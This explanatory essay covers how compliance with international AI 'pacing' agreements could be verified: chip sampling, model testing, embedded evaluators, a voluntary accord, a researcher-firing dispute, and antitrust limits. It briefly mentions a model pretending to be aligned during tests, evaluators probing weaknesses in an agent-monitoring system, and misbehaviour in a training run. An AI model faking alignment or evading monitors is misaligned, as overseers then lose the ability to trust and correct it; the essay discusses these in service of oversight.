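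*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. In 2026, Fist and colleagues still listed faster development of verification technology among the preparations the United States should make. A company that welcomes inspectors could now have its computing checked reasonably well, but two states that distrust each other could not yet rely on the same check.

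### Runs that nobody declared

Proving that there was no other run is harder, because inspectors have to account for all of a company's chips. If they have a complete list of the chips, they only need to examine a small sample. Suppose an undeclared run uses 1% of the chips, and the saved weights on any one of them would reveal it. Examining 299 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding the run. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely discovery was enough to deter cheating, and examining 39 chips would give that chance. The sample sizes are almost the same whether the company owns 100,000 chips or a million.

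The list is the weak point because no international register of AI chips exists and companies rent computing from each other as well as owning it. If the company cooperates, an evaluator can check the list against purchase records and the software that assigns jobs to chips, and can question staff. Private interviews and whistleblower protection are valuable because people who work on a large run know about it. Through these checks, the evaluator also learns how much computing the company has and how that computing is divided between research and customers. Anthropic considers information about its computing commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

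### How good an internal model is

Testing a model gives away less than inspecting its training, because an evaluator can set the model tasks and record which ones it completes without learning how the developer built it. Testing is also the most mature of the four checks, since METR has already done it at four companies.

But a good result proves only that the model can do at least that much. An evaluator may have missed a better way of using the model, and the developer may have a newer model. METR says abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic says evaluators must also be able to tell when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned.

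A company that wants credit for pacing must prove that it has no better model, much as a firm in a patent race might try to prove it is behind. For that claim to be believable, evaluators need to see which models exist and how they were trained, so the company has to reveal a great deal even if the test itself reveals very little.

### Which model customers are using

A developer might have one model evaluated and then deploy another, or change the model after the evaluation. When the weights are public, outsiders can test for this by comparing a service's answers with the original model's. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different answers.

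When a developer keeps its model's weights secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, outsiders have no original to compare the deployed model against. The developer could instead give evaluators a fingerprint of the model they tested and use confidential computing to show that the deployed model has the same fingerprint. Competitors would learn almost nothing else from this, but it would do little to reassure them because they worry mainly about models that are not deployed.

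### Calls for pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not call for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together don't exist.

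The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

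In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed its own stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did.

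Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Competitors would then see less of each other's progress, as they would with any delay in releasing models.

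President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could keep their promises and produce results that nobody could compare.

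In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. By December, companies had partly carried out the first step of the September plan, but had no common limit on the rate of progress for anyone to verify.

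### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as still off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly that it thinks a removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

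This right to object is useful because rivals learn little from a gap in a report alone. If an evaluator can point out that a company cut a passage without good reason, readers at least know where to be suspicious.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose a division of the consulting firm Accenture and is paying for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since late 2025. A group of evaluators has argued that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with. METR takes no payment for its evaluations. A competitor would have good reason to trust an all-clear from METR more than one from the other evaluators.

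OpenAI moved more cautiously. Over the summer it tried out the idea with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that brief projects with limited access to staff fall well short of Altman's promise.

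| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some staff connected with monitoring | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI removed |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | About as much as internal risk assessors, with three exceptions | Its own findings, and objections to removals |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with limits on the use of what employees say |
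| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models and the tests of their alignment | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's new project at OpenAI examines misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For the first time, an outsider with a regular agreement can study a particular frontier training run from its internal records. But METR is looking for signs of misalignment in a run that both sides agreed on, not checking how fast OpenAI is advancing or whether other runs exist. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

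Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. In a later post, thezvi concludes that neither company offers fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. That seems right, and it is a particular problem for pacing. A new architecture could make a model much better with the same amount of computing, and METR usually can't see architectural details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic tries to share such details when the need is great enough.

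### A dispute over talking to METR

Evaluators depend on employees willing to explain things to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the same incident.

According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals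 in open letter*, the three said they had kept board members and senior executives informed of their outside contacts. They also said Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email.

OpenAI's research leaders disputed this account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI was still committed to embedding outside assessors. The November agreements at least partly support that last claim.

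OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or how, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The effect on other employees may be the same either way, because someone who doesn't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell an evaluator less. A company that can't rely on its staff to protect secrets will also show evaluators less, so both sides have an interest in written rules about what employees may share. METR suggested in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

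### Antitrust law and trade secrets

Companies could avoid much of this by telling each other how fast they are going, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Courts may judge other forms of cooperation by the rule of reason, comparing the benefits with the harm to competition.

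A promise by several AI companies to slow down together could look like a restriction of output. The firm thinks a court would see an agreement to do joint safety research very differently, as long as each company set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research limited protection. Amodei accepts that the second step of his plan may need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

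Under antitrust law, exchanging information is less risky for competitors than agreeing on how fast to develop AI, but it still carries risk. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges, and they may treat them as evidence of a hidden agreement. A company that decides on its own to admit an evaluator avoids this problem because it hasn't coordinated with anyone. Holland & Knight note that this part of the plan doesn't require any agreement between competitors.

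Trade-secret law also discourages companies from publishing their training methods. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer loses this protection for its methods if it publishes them, but can keep it while showing them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this immunity doesn't cover an employee who goes to a private evaluator.

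### Who has to find out

Fudenberg and Koh suggested using embedded evaluators to shorten a rival's detection lag. These evaluators can learn of a new model within days, but under 2026 arrangements they mostly have to keep it confidential until they publish.

The summer pilot at OpenAI gives an idea of how long public disclosure can take. METR and Redwood examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and finished on 11 August. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported the public summary on 22 October, 93 days after the date it described. OpenAI itself received a 61-page report. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double about every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, newer models would be about 35% more capable in software and 53% more capable in cybersecurity than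 a model described in a 93-day-old report.

Reporting to the government doesn't help a competing company learn of a developer's decisions any sooner, because the reports are confidential. It does allow the government to act, for instance by limiting how fast all its companies develop AI, and to give a foreign government assurances about them. Publication informs every rival at once, including foreign ones, but companies withhold from their public reports the details of computing and training that would best show whether they were limiting their pace. Direct disclosure to a competitor would be fastest, but it also carries the greatest risk of copying and antitrust problems.

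An evaluator could instead give rivals frequent reports that reveal very little. Suppose METR checked at the end of each month whether a company had stayed within a published limit on its training, and announced only yes or no a week later. If the check always worked, competitors would learn of a secret breach after 22 days on average and 37 at most, without learning anything about the company's methods. The American missile sensor of the 1980s worked on the same principle.

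METR already has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is an obvious candidate to check whether they keep to limits on training runs. However, Anthropic has walled off the METR team in its offices even from other METR staff who work with the company, so METR can't currently combine what it knows about the two companies. It could still say separately whether each was keeping to its limits, if both companies made those limits precise enough to check and let it see every run. Because a false alarm could restart the race, METR would probably need an "uncertain" answer as well as yes and no, and competitors would have to decide beforehand how long to wait while it investigated.
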